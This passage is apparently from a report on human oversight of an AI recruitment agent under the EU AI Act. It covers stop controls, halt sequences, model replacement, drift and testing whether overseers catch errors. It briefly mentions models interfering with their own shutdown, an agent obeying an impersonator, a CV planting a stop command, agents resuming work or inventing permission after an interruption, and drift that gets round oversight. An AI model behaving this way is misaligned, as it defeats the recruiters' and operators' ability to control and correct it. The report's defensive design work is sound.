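Cutting the power stops a saw, but revoking an agent's credentials may not stop other systems from following instructions it has already given them. For example, an email service will still send a message the agent has scheduled. Some services also issue temporary keys that keep working until they expire, often for an hour. The software company should therefore send every action through a gateway, a piece of its own software between the agent and the connected systems, which can refuse actions immediately. The approval gate needs something like this anyway.

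*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar range, from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination. Throttling, which means slowing the agent down, would be a useful addition to the four levels. A recruiter who isn't sure whether something is wrong could cut the agent from 25 applications at a time to one and watch what it does.

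Many existing agents don't offer this much choice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four agents that run autonomously had no documented stop option: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Three of these are platforms for automating business tasks, and a company might well use one to build a recruitment agent. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the agent from use.

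Staufer and colleagues did not test any of the agents, and they used a cut-off date of the end of 2025. An agent may have a stop that its developer added this year or never documented, and a documented stop may work badly. A company choosing a platform should ask for a demonstration of stopping one run out of several, because that is the function most likely to be missing.

### Keeping the stop outside the model

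In tests, models have sometimes interfered with their own shutdown, so the stop must not depend on the model complying. Perez points out that the program that carries out the model's requests is ordinary software, which people can stop whatever text the model produces.

The opposite failure is an agent that stops for the wrong person. Perez describes a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An applicant could try something similar by writing in her CV that the employer has suspended all recruitment. The stop should therefore be a control on the recruiter's screen that works only when the recruiter is logged in. The agent should never take a command to stop or resume from text it reads while working.

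### The halt sequence

When a recruiter halts all runs, the software should do the following in order:

1. **Block new actions.** The gateway refuses every new request from the agent and from any other agent working for it. The software also withdraws all open approval requests.
2. **Cancel calls to the model.** The software makes no new calls and discards any response that still arrives.
3. **Settle actions in flight.** These are actions that the software has sent to a connected system without yet getting a reply. The software checks that system's records to see which ones took effect, then completes or cancels whatever is half done.
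4. **Stop sub-agents.** These are agents to which the main agent has delegated part of the work, such as checking a diploma.
5. **Record the state.** The log shows where each run stopped and what became of each action.
6. **Tell the overseer what is unfinished.** The recruiter gets a short list of cases that need a person, with the most urgent first.

The approval requests in the first step are easy to forget. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which describes the software around a model that turns it into an agent, warns that if a request stays on the screen after a stop, a late click can still run the requested step. It also compares checking for a stop once per step with checking before every action and every model call. Checking once per step adds less overhead, but an action can still run between checks.

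The third step takes the most care, because the cancel function in ready-made agent software often does less than its name suggests. *Airlock* (2026) compares several products. Cancelling a run in LangGraph stops its process, but an action may already have started. OpenAI's Agents SDK can interrupt some tools when they next wait for something, but doesn't stop others at all. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message keep processing it. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

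A stop button that only calls one of these functions probably does not satisfy Article 14(4)(e). The recruiter would see that the run had ended, but the calendar service would still be moving an interview. Even careful designs can fail occasionally. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports that one of its stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and that nobody found the cause.

Sub-agents can be hard to find once they are running. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends reliably tracking every sub-process that an agent has started or delegated, so a stop can reach all of them. For the recruitment agent, the simplest method is to give each sub-agent the run number of the application it serves and make it use the same gateway. The block in the first step then applies to a sub-agent even if the software takes a while to shut it down.

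*Agentao* (2026) describes software that logs cancellation as a separate outcome, alongside completion and failure, so that the log never shows an action that began but has no ending. The recruitment agent needs these three outcomes and a fourth, "unknown", for cases where the connected system doesn't respond. If the agent logged those cases as cancelled, a recruiter might book an interview that the agent had already booked.

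### What happens while the agent is stopping

Suppose the agent handles 25 applications at once and takes an action on each every four seconds, which is 25 / 4 = 6.25 actions a second in total. If a stop takes effect after ten seconds, the agent completes about 62 more actions after the recruiter presses the button.

Most of these would be harmless look-ups. If two of the 15 steps in each run can change a record, about eight of the 62 would be changes. Without the approval gate, some of those eight could be rejections. But the gate already holds messages to applicants and cancellations of other people's interviews, so the eight would be bookings and notes, which the employer can reverse.

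The order of the halt sequence affects how many actions get through after a stop. If the gateway refuses new actions within a fifth of a second, only about one more gets through, even if the rest of the sequence takes the full ten seconds. If each run instead checks for a stop only once per step, up to 25 could get through, one for each run.

A person's reaction time matters far more than the software's. At this speed, a run of 15 steps takes a minute, and the agent, handling 25 applications at a time, finishes the day's 200 in eight minutes. A recruiter who took five minutes to notice a fault would press the button after 1,875 of the day's 3,000 actions. Making the stop ten seconds faster wouldn't help if nobody were watching. Running two applications at a time might be better. This would spread the work over an hour and 40 minutes, and the recruiters need ten hours to review the results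 anyway.

### Who controls each step

If the software company runs the agent's loop on its own servers, it controls nearly the whole sequence. It controls much less of it if the loop runs on the model provider's servers:

| Step | Loop on the software company's servers | Loop on the model provider's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Block new actions | Software company | Software company for tools behind its own gateway, model provider for the rest |
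| Cancel calls to the model | Software company | Model provider |
| Settle actions in flight | Software company, from the connected systems' records | Software company, but it needs the model provider's log to know what to look for |
| Stop sub-agents | Software company | Model provider |
| Record the state | Software company | Each company for its own part |
| Tell the overseer | Software company | Software company, relying on the model provider's report |

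The employer also has some control because it owns the calendar and the email accounts. Its IT staff can block the agent's access without asking either company. They may not know which accounts the agent uses, so the instructions for use should list them and explain how to block each one. More generally, Perez points out that the developer, the deployer and the operator of the infrastructure can each stop only part of an agentic system.

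*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that whoever controls the agent's execution environment be responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects. If the agent runs on the model provider's servers, some of that responsibility would fall on the model provider. The recommendation creates no duty under the Act, so the software company has to secure the model provider's help by contract or, more dependably, keep every tool that changes anything behind its own gateway.

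### Safe states for the recruitment agent

Whether a halted agent is in a safe state depends on what it was doing when it stopped. The company can work through its inventory of actions and decide what the software should do with each kind if a stop interrupts it:

| Action | What a stop may leave behind | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Read an application | A partial reading | The application returns to the queue as unread |
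| Recommend a result | A proposal that no recruiter has reviewed | The proposal stays visible, but nobody can approve it until the halt ends |
| Send a rejection | An approved email in its two-day hold | The email stays on hold until a recruiter releases it |
| Invite a candidate | A reserved slot and an unsent invitation | The slot stays reserved, and a recruiter sends the invitation or releases the slot that day |
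| Book an interview | A time in the calendar but no room | The software completes the booking or releases the time |
| Cancel another candidate's interview | A cancelled slot and a candidate who doesn't know | The software restores the slot if it is still free. Otherwise, a recruiter phones the candidate |
| Save a note | Half a note | The previous version of the note |

Several of these safe states need one more action after the stop, such as releasing a room. The agent can't take that action because the gateway is blocking its requests. A separate clean-up routine should do it, using fixed rules and without calling the model. The routine should have its own credentials so that it keeps working if the company withdraws the agent's credentials in an emergency. It can use the same compensating actions that recruiters use to reverse a decision.

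About 340 approved rejection emails are on hold at any moment. If a recruiter stops the agent because its recommendations have gone wrong, those emails should stay on hold, but if she stops it because the calendar service is down, holding them delays the answers needlessly. It seems best to hold them by default and let a recruiter release them, since a rejection that arrives a day late does less damage than a wrong one.

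### Whether agents can have a safe state at all

Gardhouse and Oueslati doubt that a stop of this kind is always possible. They argue that agents acting directly on outside systems may take irreversible steps, may have no clearly defined safe state to return to, and may act too fast for a stop to be technically feasible. They also criticise Article 14 for treating oversight mainly as human attention, when controlling an agent requires technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automated logging.

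The first part of this argument is stricter than Article 14(4)(e), which requires the system to come to a halt in a safe state but not to return to an earlier one. A lift that loses its main power and lowers itself to the nearest floor is in a safe state, even though the passengers are not back where they got in. The recruitment agent can likewise halt safely after sending a rejection, as long as it sends no more and somebody knows which one went out. The harm from the first rejection remains, and only the approval gate or the hold period could have prevented it.

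The point about speed is harder to answer, as the five-minute example shows. Part of the answer is to let software stop the agent before a person gets involved. The limit of 20 bookings an hour works whether or not anyone is watching, and an alarm can pause all runs before it alerts a recruiter. For this reason, *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests giving automated oversight systems permission to stop agents. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations before they happened, on average 3.7 steps ahead. If an agent takes a step every four seconds, that gives about 15 seconds of warning, which is easily enough time for a program to act but not for a recruiter who is reading something else.

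Article 14 does not rule out automatic stops, and they fit among the measures that Article 14(3) lets a provider build into the system. But Gardhouse and Oueslati are right that the list in Article 14(4) describes what people must be able to do and omits the technical mechanisms. A provider could read the list and wrongly conclude that adding a stop button is enough.

Another weakness of automatic limits is that they catch only what somebody decided to count. If the agent books 15 interviews an hour, all for the wrong candidates, it stays below the limit. Staging an action, as the hold period does, gives people time to find such mistakes, but it suits only actions that can be delayed without much harm. Narrower permissions remove a danger completely, though the agent then can't do that part of the job. The recruitment agent doesn't need permission to delete applications, but it must be able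 to book interviews to be much use as a scheduler.

Some actions, such as sending ambulances, are urgent, irreversible and essential to the system's purpose, and look normal individually. Annex III lists systems that dispatch emergency services as high-risk. The provider can't hold an ambulance for two days or limit how many emergencies occur. The objection is largely correct for such actions, because a stop can only prevent the next mistake. The provider can still let the system recommend an ambulance and have a person dispatch it. If the provider can't define a safe state for an action and won't give the action to a person, it is hard to see how the system could meet Article 14(4)(e). The words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow some flexibility, but probably not enough to permit this.

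### Stops that cause harm

Stopping a system can itself cause harm. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process was controlling, so trained operators have to shut it down in a fixed order. Even an escalator's emergency stop can injure riders, which is why ordinary stops slow it gradually.

Like the chemical plant, software that dispatches ambulances cannot safely just stop, because callers would wait while nobody assigned them a vehicle. Its safe state has to include a handover that gives human dispatchers the open calls, the position of each vehicle and the assignments already made. The dispatchers also need enough practice to work without the software.

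Stopping the recruitment agent is less dangerous, but it still disrupts hiring. Unless the employer has five recruiters to spare to handle applications by hand, it will have a backlog by the evening. Candidates who were about to get an interview time hear nothing, and some will accept other jobs. The same happens if the model provider withdraws the model, but then the employer doesn't choose when. A recruiter who knows this may hesitate to press the stop button on a suspicion.

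People don't always use a stop that is in front of them. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without anyone pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. Two incidents don't prove that the campaign worked, but it takes little effort to tell people that they are allowed to stop something.

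The employer should therefore let any recruiter pause one run or all of them without asking, and should make clear that nobody will blame her for a false alarm. A 20-minute pause delays the work very little if the agent can do a day's work in eight minutes. Withdrawing credentials is more disruptive, so the employer could reserve it for a few named people. California's rules for oil refineries, which Perez also describes, divide this authority in a similar way. Any employee may recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. The recruitment agent should run only when a supervisor is available to confirm the stronger stops.

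### Restarting after a halt

Restarting should be harder than stopping, and the agent must not decide that the problem is over. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, counts an agent's behaviour after an interruption as safe if it holds or cancels queued work, preserves its progress, reports its status and waits for explicit permission to resume. The behaviour is unsafe if the agent acknowledges the interruption but carries on, or invents the permission. The software company should enforce the same rule in the gateway, which should stay closed until a named person opens it.

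That person needs to know why the agent stopped. She should also have dealt with the list of unfinished cases, or passed it to somebody who will. If she stopped the agent because it was misreading dates and nobody has found the cause, it will keep misreading them after a restart. The log should record who restarted the agent and why.

Resuming from a saved state can repeat work. *Airlock* notes that going back to an earlier point in LangGraph re-runs every later step, so an agent that had booked an interview just before the halt might book it again. The usual remedy is to give each action a unique number. If the gateway receives the number of an action it has already carried out, it returns the earlier result without repeating the action. The software should also recheck anything that may have changed during the halt, such as whether an interview slot is still free, and ask again for every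 approval that the stop withdrew.

The company also needs a plan for the backlog. After a halt of three working days, 600 applications are waiting. At full speed, the agent would process them in 24 minutes and leave the recruiters with 30 hours of reviewing on top of the normal ten hours a day. They would probably start approving without reading. The company could instead release 50 of the waiting applications each day, which would add two and a half hours of daily reviewing and clear the backlog in 12 working days. On the first morning after the halt, the company would be wise to start with a single run and have a recruiter watch it from beginning to end.

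## Handling changes to the underlying model

A change to the rented model can make the agent's error rates, alarm limits and instructions for use wrong all at once. The software company therefore needs to control when the model changes, find out what is different afterwards, and have a tested alternative in case the model becomes unavailable. It also needs to know when the law treats the changed agent as a new system.

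### What can change

Using a model snapshot, a fixed and dated version that the company selects by name, prevents only one of the five main kinds of change:

| Change | Example | How the company finds out | Does a snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version behind the same name | The name the agent calls now leads to a newer model | From the model provider or its own tests | Yes |
| Retired snapshot | The model provider switches off the version the agent uses | From a retirement notice | No |
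| Altered safety filters | A filter starts blocking nurses' CVs that mention opioids | Often only from a rise in refusals | No, because filters can run outside the model |
| Suspended model | The model provider withdraws the model at short notice | Calls to the model fail | No |
| Drift inside the agent | Saved notes or a new tool alter the agent's recommendations | From its own records | No |

If the agent's software treated a blocked response as a missing qualification, the nurse could be rejected because of a filter meant to stop drug dealers. The software should pass every refusal by the model to a recruiter, without a recommendation, and count refusals separately from other escalations.

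CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) sorts changes by whether they occur in the model, the rest of the system, the safeguards, or the organisation. Organisational changes include new arrangements for human oversight. If the software company shortened the two-day hold on rejections, the model would stay the same, but recruiters would have less time to correct a mistake. The company should test that change as carefully as it would a new model.

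### Fixed versions and their retirement

Model providers commonly offer a model under both a dated name, which refers to one snapshot, and a general name, which refers to whichever version the provider currently recommends. An agent that uses the general name can change suddenly when the provider switches versions.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. The June version also made more formatting mistakes when writing code, such as adding characters that stopped the code from running. Both versions are obsolete, but the formatting problem is still relevant to agents. If a new model writes "3 March" where the old one wrote "2026-03-03",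 the calendar service may reject the booking even though the model chose the right day.

A snapshot prevents such surprises until the model provider retires it. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gave customers three months' notice before removing the preview version of GPT-4.5 from its API. Google offered two weeks' notice by email before changing the model behind a name ending in "latest". Providers revise these terms, so the software company should rely on the notice period in its own contract, not the one on a provider's web page.

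The company should also check that it is getting the version it asked for. If each response includes the identifier of the model that produced it, the gateway can hold the agent's next action whenever that identifier differs from the approved one.

### When the model provider suspends a model

A suspension may come without notice. Claude Fable 5's suspension in 2026 lasted roughly 18 days, which is a realistic length for the software company to plan for. In that time, which includes about 13 working days, the employer would receive 2,600 applications. Handling them by hand would take 520 hours. If the applications were held until the suspension ended, and the company then released 50 a day on top of the normal load, clearing the backlog would take more than ten weeks.

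Suspensions can also be partial. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a pause on training, evaluation and tool-using inference (running a trained model with access to tools) for its most capable models. Press coverage treated this as a pause in training, and it is unclear whether paying customers lost access. A pause on tool use that applied to customers would stop the recruitment agent but leave an ordinary chat assistant running.

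The company should therefore have a fallback model ready before release. A second model from the same provider is convenient but may become unavailable for the same reason as the first, so a model from a different provider or an open-weight model is safer. With an error rate of 5%, the fallback would make 26 more wrong recommendations than the usual model over 13 working days, and recruiters would still review each one. For most employers, these extra errors are better than leaving 2,600 applicants without an answer.

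The fallback model needs its own test results, instructions and alarm limits. The software shouldn't switch to it without notifying the recruiter, because a recruiter who believes she is overseeing the usual model will look for the wrong mistakes. The fallback model can change too, so the company should retest it every few months.

### When a change requires a new conformity assessment

In a conformity assessment, a provider shows before release that its system meets the high-risk requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if only the current deployer will keep using the system. The software company therefore can't avoid reassessment by limiting an upgrade to existing customers. The recruitment agent's provider carries out this assessment without an outside body, so most of the cost is testing and documentation.

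Under Article 3(23), a change after release is substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or modifies the intended purpose.

The definition doesn't depend on who made the change, so an unannounced update by the model provider could be a substantial modification of the recruitment agent even if nobody at the software company touched it. It seems more natural to read this as the model provider changing its own product, with the software company still responsible for the agent because it chose to call the model by a name that could later point to a different version. But a lawyer might argue that the update makes the model provider the agent's provider under Article 25(1)(b), which covers third parties that substantially modify a high-risk system.

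Deciding when a change "affects" compliance is harder. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page more loosely covers any change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A new language model seems at least as important to the recruitment agent as a new operating system. But if every change that might conceivably affect compliance counted, the company would have to reassess the agent after almost every update.

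The Blue Guide, the European Commission's non-binding handbook on EU product rules, has a narrower test for software. As *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains, a software update creates a new product only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The update modifies the product's original functions, type or performance, and the initial risk assessment did not anticipate this.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
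3. Somebody makes the modified product available on the market or puts it into service.

An unforeseen update that raised the agent's error rate from 4% to 6% would meet the first two conditions. It is doubtful whether it would meet the third if the employer simply kept using the agent, but that does not matter for high-risk AI, because Article 43(4) covers continued use by the current deployer. An update that lowered the error rate to 3% without creating new risks would not meet the second condition. The company would still have to correct the accuracy figure in the instructions, even if it needed no new assessment.

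CERRE notes that the Blue Guide treats updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. After a substantial modification, the Blue Guide also lets the provider reuse earlier tests and documents for anything the change did not affect. If the recruitment agent gets a new model, the provider might not have to repeat the tests of the log's storage and the recruiters' login, but it would have to repeat those of accuracy, bias and explanations.

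### Whether the company can plan a replacement in advance

The software company knows before release that it will eventually have to replace the model. If it plans for the replacement in the conformity assessment, the change may not count as a substantial modification.

Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation, but its wording refers to systems that continue to learn after release. Recital 128 describes this learning as automatically adapting how functions are carried out. An agent isn't learning in that sense when its provider swaps one fixed model for another, so the provider probably can't rely on this exemption.

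Article 3(23) offers a better argument because it excludes any foreseen or planned change from the definition of substantial modification, whether or not the system learns. The special exemption for learning systems still has a purpose on this reading, even though planned learning would already fall outside the definition. It makes clear that a learning system can qualify even though nobody approves each change separately, and it specifies where the provider must document the limits. Annex IV, point 2(f), to which the exemption refers, also requires a description of pre-determined changes to the AI system in general, not just those that result from learning.

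A sentence such as "we may replace the model from time to time" would hardly be enough. It would cover a model twice as bad as the first. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but the company can assess the limits within which it will accept one. For the recruitment agent, a change plan could require that:

- the replacement is a later version from the same model provider, or the fallback model the company has already tested;
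- the agent's purpose, steps, tools, permissions and approval gates stay the same;
- the error rate on the same test applications is at most one percentage point higher than the old version's, with separate limits for scanned documents and for each language;
- the test with paired names shows no sign of a preference;
- recruiters in a trial catch at least as many planted errors as before;
- a named person compares the results with these limits before the new version goes into use.

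The company could argue strongly that a replacement within these limits was foreseen. If the replacement broke a limit, or if the company wanted to add a tool at the same time, the plan would no longer apply and the company would have to consider a new assessment. Switching to the fallback model is the safest change, because the company can test that model fully during the initial assessment and will know that the assessment covered it.

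The trial with recruiters matters because a more accurate model can still be harder to oversee. For example, OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, a change that an accuracy test alone would not detect.

CERRE gives a hiring example close to this one, in which the vendor of a screening system replaces the underlying model and the system's accuracy changes significantly. It doesn't give a firm answer, because the result depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. It adds that providers can choose how broad to make that assessment. A broad one takes more work before release but leaves less to reassess later.

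The plan should also cover settings that the employer can change. In another of CERRE's variants, the HR department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's interface, which may shift the risks without any change to the code. The vendor could test the system at both ends of each permitted range and block settings outside it.

Even a planned change to one system can make others that rely on it work worse. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' surgical risk and two others use its scores to advise on anaesthesia and watch for deterioration after surgery. A routine update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but slightly changes what its scores mean, so the other two may work worse although nobody changed them. The same could happen in recruitment if a second agent suggests any past applicant with a score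 above 70 and a new model scores everybody five points higher. The second agent would start recommending people it would previously have passed over. The company should list every system that uses the agent's output and retest those too.

The European Commission must develop guidelines on substantial modification, according to its *Article 96* page, but none seem to have appeared. The closest substitute is guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, whose definition of substantial modification has a similar structure. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced non-binding guidance on that law, including substantial modification, with 67 practical examples. CERRE found the method in the earlier draft useful. The method is to check whether an update creates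 new ways to attack the product or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The same method could work for wrongful rejections, but the thresholds for security flaws wouldn't apply.

If a company releases its agent shortly before the high-risk rules apply, the system stays outside those rules until its design changes significantly. Recital 177 treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But a company that never carried out a conformity assessment could not have foreseen a new model in one. It would still be wise to write the change plan, though an authority might not accept it as a substitute for the assessment.

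### How many applications a comparison needs

Suppose the old version gets 4% of recommendations wrong and the company wants to know whether a new one gets 6% wrong. At 200 applications a day, that would be four extra errors every working day. If each version judges a separate random sample, the number of applications needed per version is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.02² ≈ 1,860

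The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the two versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Detecting a smaller change takes many more applications, about 6,700 per version for a rise from 4% to 5%.

The company can usually test fewer applications if it gives both versions the same ones. Only the applications that exactly one version gets wrong help show which version is better, and the fewer of these there are, the less chance can obscure a real difference. If the new version repeats three-quarters of the old one's errors, both are wrong for 3% of applications, only the old one for 1%, and only the new one for 3%. The number of applications needed then falls to about 780.

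The saving depends on this overlap. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the company would need about 1,870 applications, no fewer than with separate samples. Its existing set of 1,475 is large enough if the new version repeats at least about a third of the old one's mistakes.

With that set and the three-quarters overlap, the company might find 44 applications that only the new version got wrong and 15 that only the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally accurate, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests.

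A test can find no significant difference between the two versions even when the new one is worse. A test on 100 applications would rarely detect a difference of two percentage points, so a careless company could approve almost any model by testing it on too few. The company should calculate a confidence interval for the difference in error rates and require all of it to lie below the limit in the change plan. If both versions have a 4% error rate and each makes an error the other avoids on 1% of applications, the interval for 1,475 applications extends about 0.7 points either side of zero, within the one-point limit. If the new version did half a point worse, the interval would reach 1.2 points and the company would need to test more applications before it could approve the change.

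The new version may also read scans better but mark down applicants with career breaks, which would leave the total at 4%. The company should therefore compare each important group separately and have somebody read every application on which the versions disagree.

### Replacing the model step by step

For a planned replacement, the company could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the new version by its dated name, and record its settings, instructions and tools. Change nothing else at the same time, or it will be impossible to tell what caused a difference.
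2. Run both versions on the test set, and repeat some runs of the old version to find out how often it disagrees with itself.
3. Rerun the oversight tests. The approval gate is ordinary software and should work as before, but the confidence figures need new comparisons with correct answers, and the 8% escalation rate behind the daily alarm may have moved. If the new model answers twice as fast, the agent will also complete twice as many actions before a stop takes effect.
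4. Run both versions in parallel for two weeks on copies of new applications. Only the old version's recommendations reach the recruiters who decide.
5. Decide, using the limits in the change plan. Record whether the change is a substantial modification and why.
6. Update the instructions for use, including the error rates and the date of the change.
7. Retrain the recruiters on what is different.
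8. Introduce the new version for new vacancies only, and keep the old one available as long as the model provider allows.

The parallel run takes little staff time. In two weeks, 2,000 applications arrive, and if the versions disagree on 4% of them, people need to judge 80. Because the recommendation is either to reject or to invite, exactly one version is wrong in each of those cases. Two recruiters who each spend three minutes on every case need eight hours in total. They shouldn't know which version made which recommendation.

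Many software companies would test the new version on a tenth of live applications. CERRE points out that such a test might count as deploying the modified system, which could trigger a new conformity assessment if the system is high-risk. The Act's exemption for research and testing before release also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate procedure for that, with safeguards such as informed consent. Running the new version on copies of applications in a test environment, where it can't affect applicants, strengthens the company's legal position but doesn't remove all doubt.

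A more accurate model can leave more mistakes uncorrected if the company skips retraining its recruiters. Suppose the old version makes 160 wrong recommendations a month, 120 of them of kinds that recruiters have learned to expect. If recruiters catch half of the expected errors and a tenth of the others, they catch 64 and miss 96. The new version makes 120 errors a month, but only 20 are of the expected kinds. At the same rates, recruiters catch 20 and miss 100. Before the switch, the company should show recruiters examples of the new errors, taken from cases where the two versions disagreed.

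Switching model versions at the start of a vacancy keeps the competition fair. If one version assesses half the applicants for a job and a stricter version assesses the rest, their ranking depends partly on the day they applied.

This makes 60 days' notice rather tight. Suppose the first seven steps take six weeks and an employer also needs six weeks to fill a vacancy. Any vacancy that opens after the middle of the third week of the notice period could still be open when the old snapshot is retired. The company should therefore begin testing when a suitable replacement appears, without waiting for the retirement notice.

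### Drift inside the agent

An agent's behaviour can also change while its model stays the same. The recruitment agent saves notes and reads them in later runs, so what it does in October depends partly on what it wrote in March.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* distinguishes three ways an agent's behaviour can change after release. Choosing tools from a documented list, looking up documents and adapting within one session are not substantial modifications if the provider foresaw, tested and documented them. Updating the model's weights from live data may be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not cover it. The hardest case is emergent drift, in which the agent finds new ways to combine its tools, accumulates memory that gradually changes what it does, or learns to get round oversight.

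The paper argues that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace can't lawfully go on the EU market. If the provider can't detect and describe the drift, it can't tell whether the agent is still within the limits of its conformity assessment. The provider then can't show that the agent meets the requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy and robustness, or monitor it properly after release. The Blue Guide test helps little because it was designed for separate updates, whereas an agent's memory can change slightly with every run.

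The argument seems sound, but it applies only to drift that the provider can't trace. The paper's own remedy is to save versions of everything that shapes the agent's behaviour, including its tools, memory and rules, and to monitor that behaviour against the conformity assessment results. Drift beyond a set threshold would trigger a reassessment, and a written procedure would determine whether the change was substantial.

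For the recruitment agent, the software could save the notes, tool list, permissions and gate rules every night. If recruiters began overturning more rejections in October, engineers could run the same 300 test applications with March's notes and with October's. If the agent made 12 errors with March's notes and 24 with October's, the engineers could remove half of October's notes at a time until they found the cause, perhaps a line recording that one hiring manager prefers people from manufacturing. They would need to repeat each run several times because the agent sometimes changes its recommendation by chance.

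Even with such records, engineers can't repeat a run from March if the model provider has since retired that month's snapshot, although the logs will still show what the agent did. The records also don't include changes to filters on the provider's servers. Comparing each month only with the last can also miss slow drift. If the error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, no single month looks unusual, but after a year the rate has gone from 4% to 6.4%. The company should therefore always compare the agent with the version it originally assessed.

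According to the paper, providers can't yet obtain validated methods for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems. This is a serious problem for a company whose screening agent, scheduler and past-applicant agent all learn from one another's notes, but less so for a company using a single agent with a short list of tools and a memory that engineers can read.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (April 2026) describes its claim as the current legal position, with enforcement of the high-risk rules expected that August. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed those rules, so an agent with untraceable drift does not yet breach them. The delay doesn't weaken the reasoning, and there may not be another. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed and do not depend on whether technical standards are ready.

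The software company can avoid much of the problem by having the agent store less information. Screening an application requires the job description and the applicant's documents, but rarely notes about earlier applicants. If the agent starts each vacancy with only the notes a recruiter has approved, and can't add tools by itself, little in it can drift.

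## Testing the oversight measures and deciding whether to release

Overseers may miss most of an agent's mistakes even if it has an approval gate, a hold period and a stop button. Because Article 14(1) requires oversight to be effective, the software company should test the finished system with recruiters before release and measure what they catch, overturn and stop.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor can work through a checklist, which might include whether overseers have been trained and whether there is a stop button. Alternatively, researchers can run experiments in which they observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. Checklists take less effort, but an auditor using one may approve oversight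 that doesn't work. Experiments need time and people trained to run them, and the results may not apply to other workplaces.

Checklists seem better suited to plain facts, such as whether the log records the model version, and experiments to anything a person has to do. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by turning to experiments when a checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can clearly confirm that a stop button exists even if nobody would dare to press it.

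### Planted errors

AESIA's forced-error mode is a good basis for the first test. Recruiters work through a queue of copied applications, and the company counts how many wrong recommendations they correct.

The queue should resemble an ordinary week, with errors in 4% of the recommendations, three minutes per application and the usual interruptions. At that rate, a test with 60 errors needs 1,500 applications and 75 hours of reviewing, or about a working day for each of ten recruiters. If half the recommendations were wrong, 120 applications would be enough, but the recruiters would be more suspicious than usual.

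The company's 1,475 test applications already contain about 59 real mistakes by the agent, so it hardly needs to invent any. Invented mistakes are also often too obvious. The recruiters who established the right answers for those applications can't take part in the test.

Suppose the recruiters catch 42 of the 60 errors, or 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57 to 80%. They would then miss about 48 of the agent's 160 wrong recommendations a month, with a range of 32 to 69. This interval is a little too narrow if some recruiters are much better than others, because six errors reviewed by one person provide less information than six reviewed by six people. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same recruiter, the 60 errors provide only as much information as about 40 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 55 and 82%.

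The company must also count the sound recommendations that recruiters wrongly overturn, since a recruiter who refused everything would catch every error. If they overturn 5% of the 3,840 sound recommendations a month, they introduce 192 mistakes while correcting 112. There would then be 240 wrong decisions a month, against 160 if nobody had reviewed anything. Reviewing reduces the total only if recruiters wrongly overturn fewer than about 2.9% of sound recommendations. (This counts wrong invitations and wrong rejections equally, although the rejections are usually worse.)

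To find out how much automation bias contributes, the company can give the same applications to other recruiters without the recommendations. If these recruiters judge 54 of the 60 correctly, seeing the recommendation probably accounts for most of the missed errors. But a test of this size can only detect large effects. With 60 errors per group, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 90% correct. Detecting a difference between 70% and 80% would take about 290 errors, or 7,250 applications, per group. The same limit applies to testing whether recruiters make better decisions when asked to check one criterion first.

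The Act sets no pass mark, so the company has to choose one. It should do so before the test because, as Langer and colleagues warn, people can justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible. If the company's risk analysis accepts at most 40 uncorrected errors a month, recruiters must catch at least 75%, and a result of 70% fails. For the whole confidence interval to lie above 75%, they would have to catch at least 52 of the 60.

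### Override exercises

In an override exercise, a recruiter has to correct a problem using the ordinary controls, without help. She might have to take an application away from the agent, overturn a rejection an hour before the email goes out, or deal with an applicant who has already read the rejection email.

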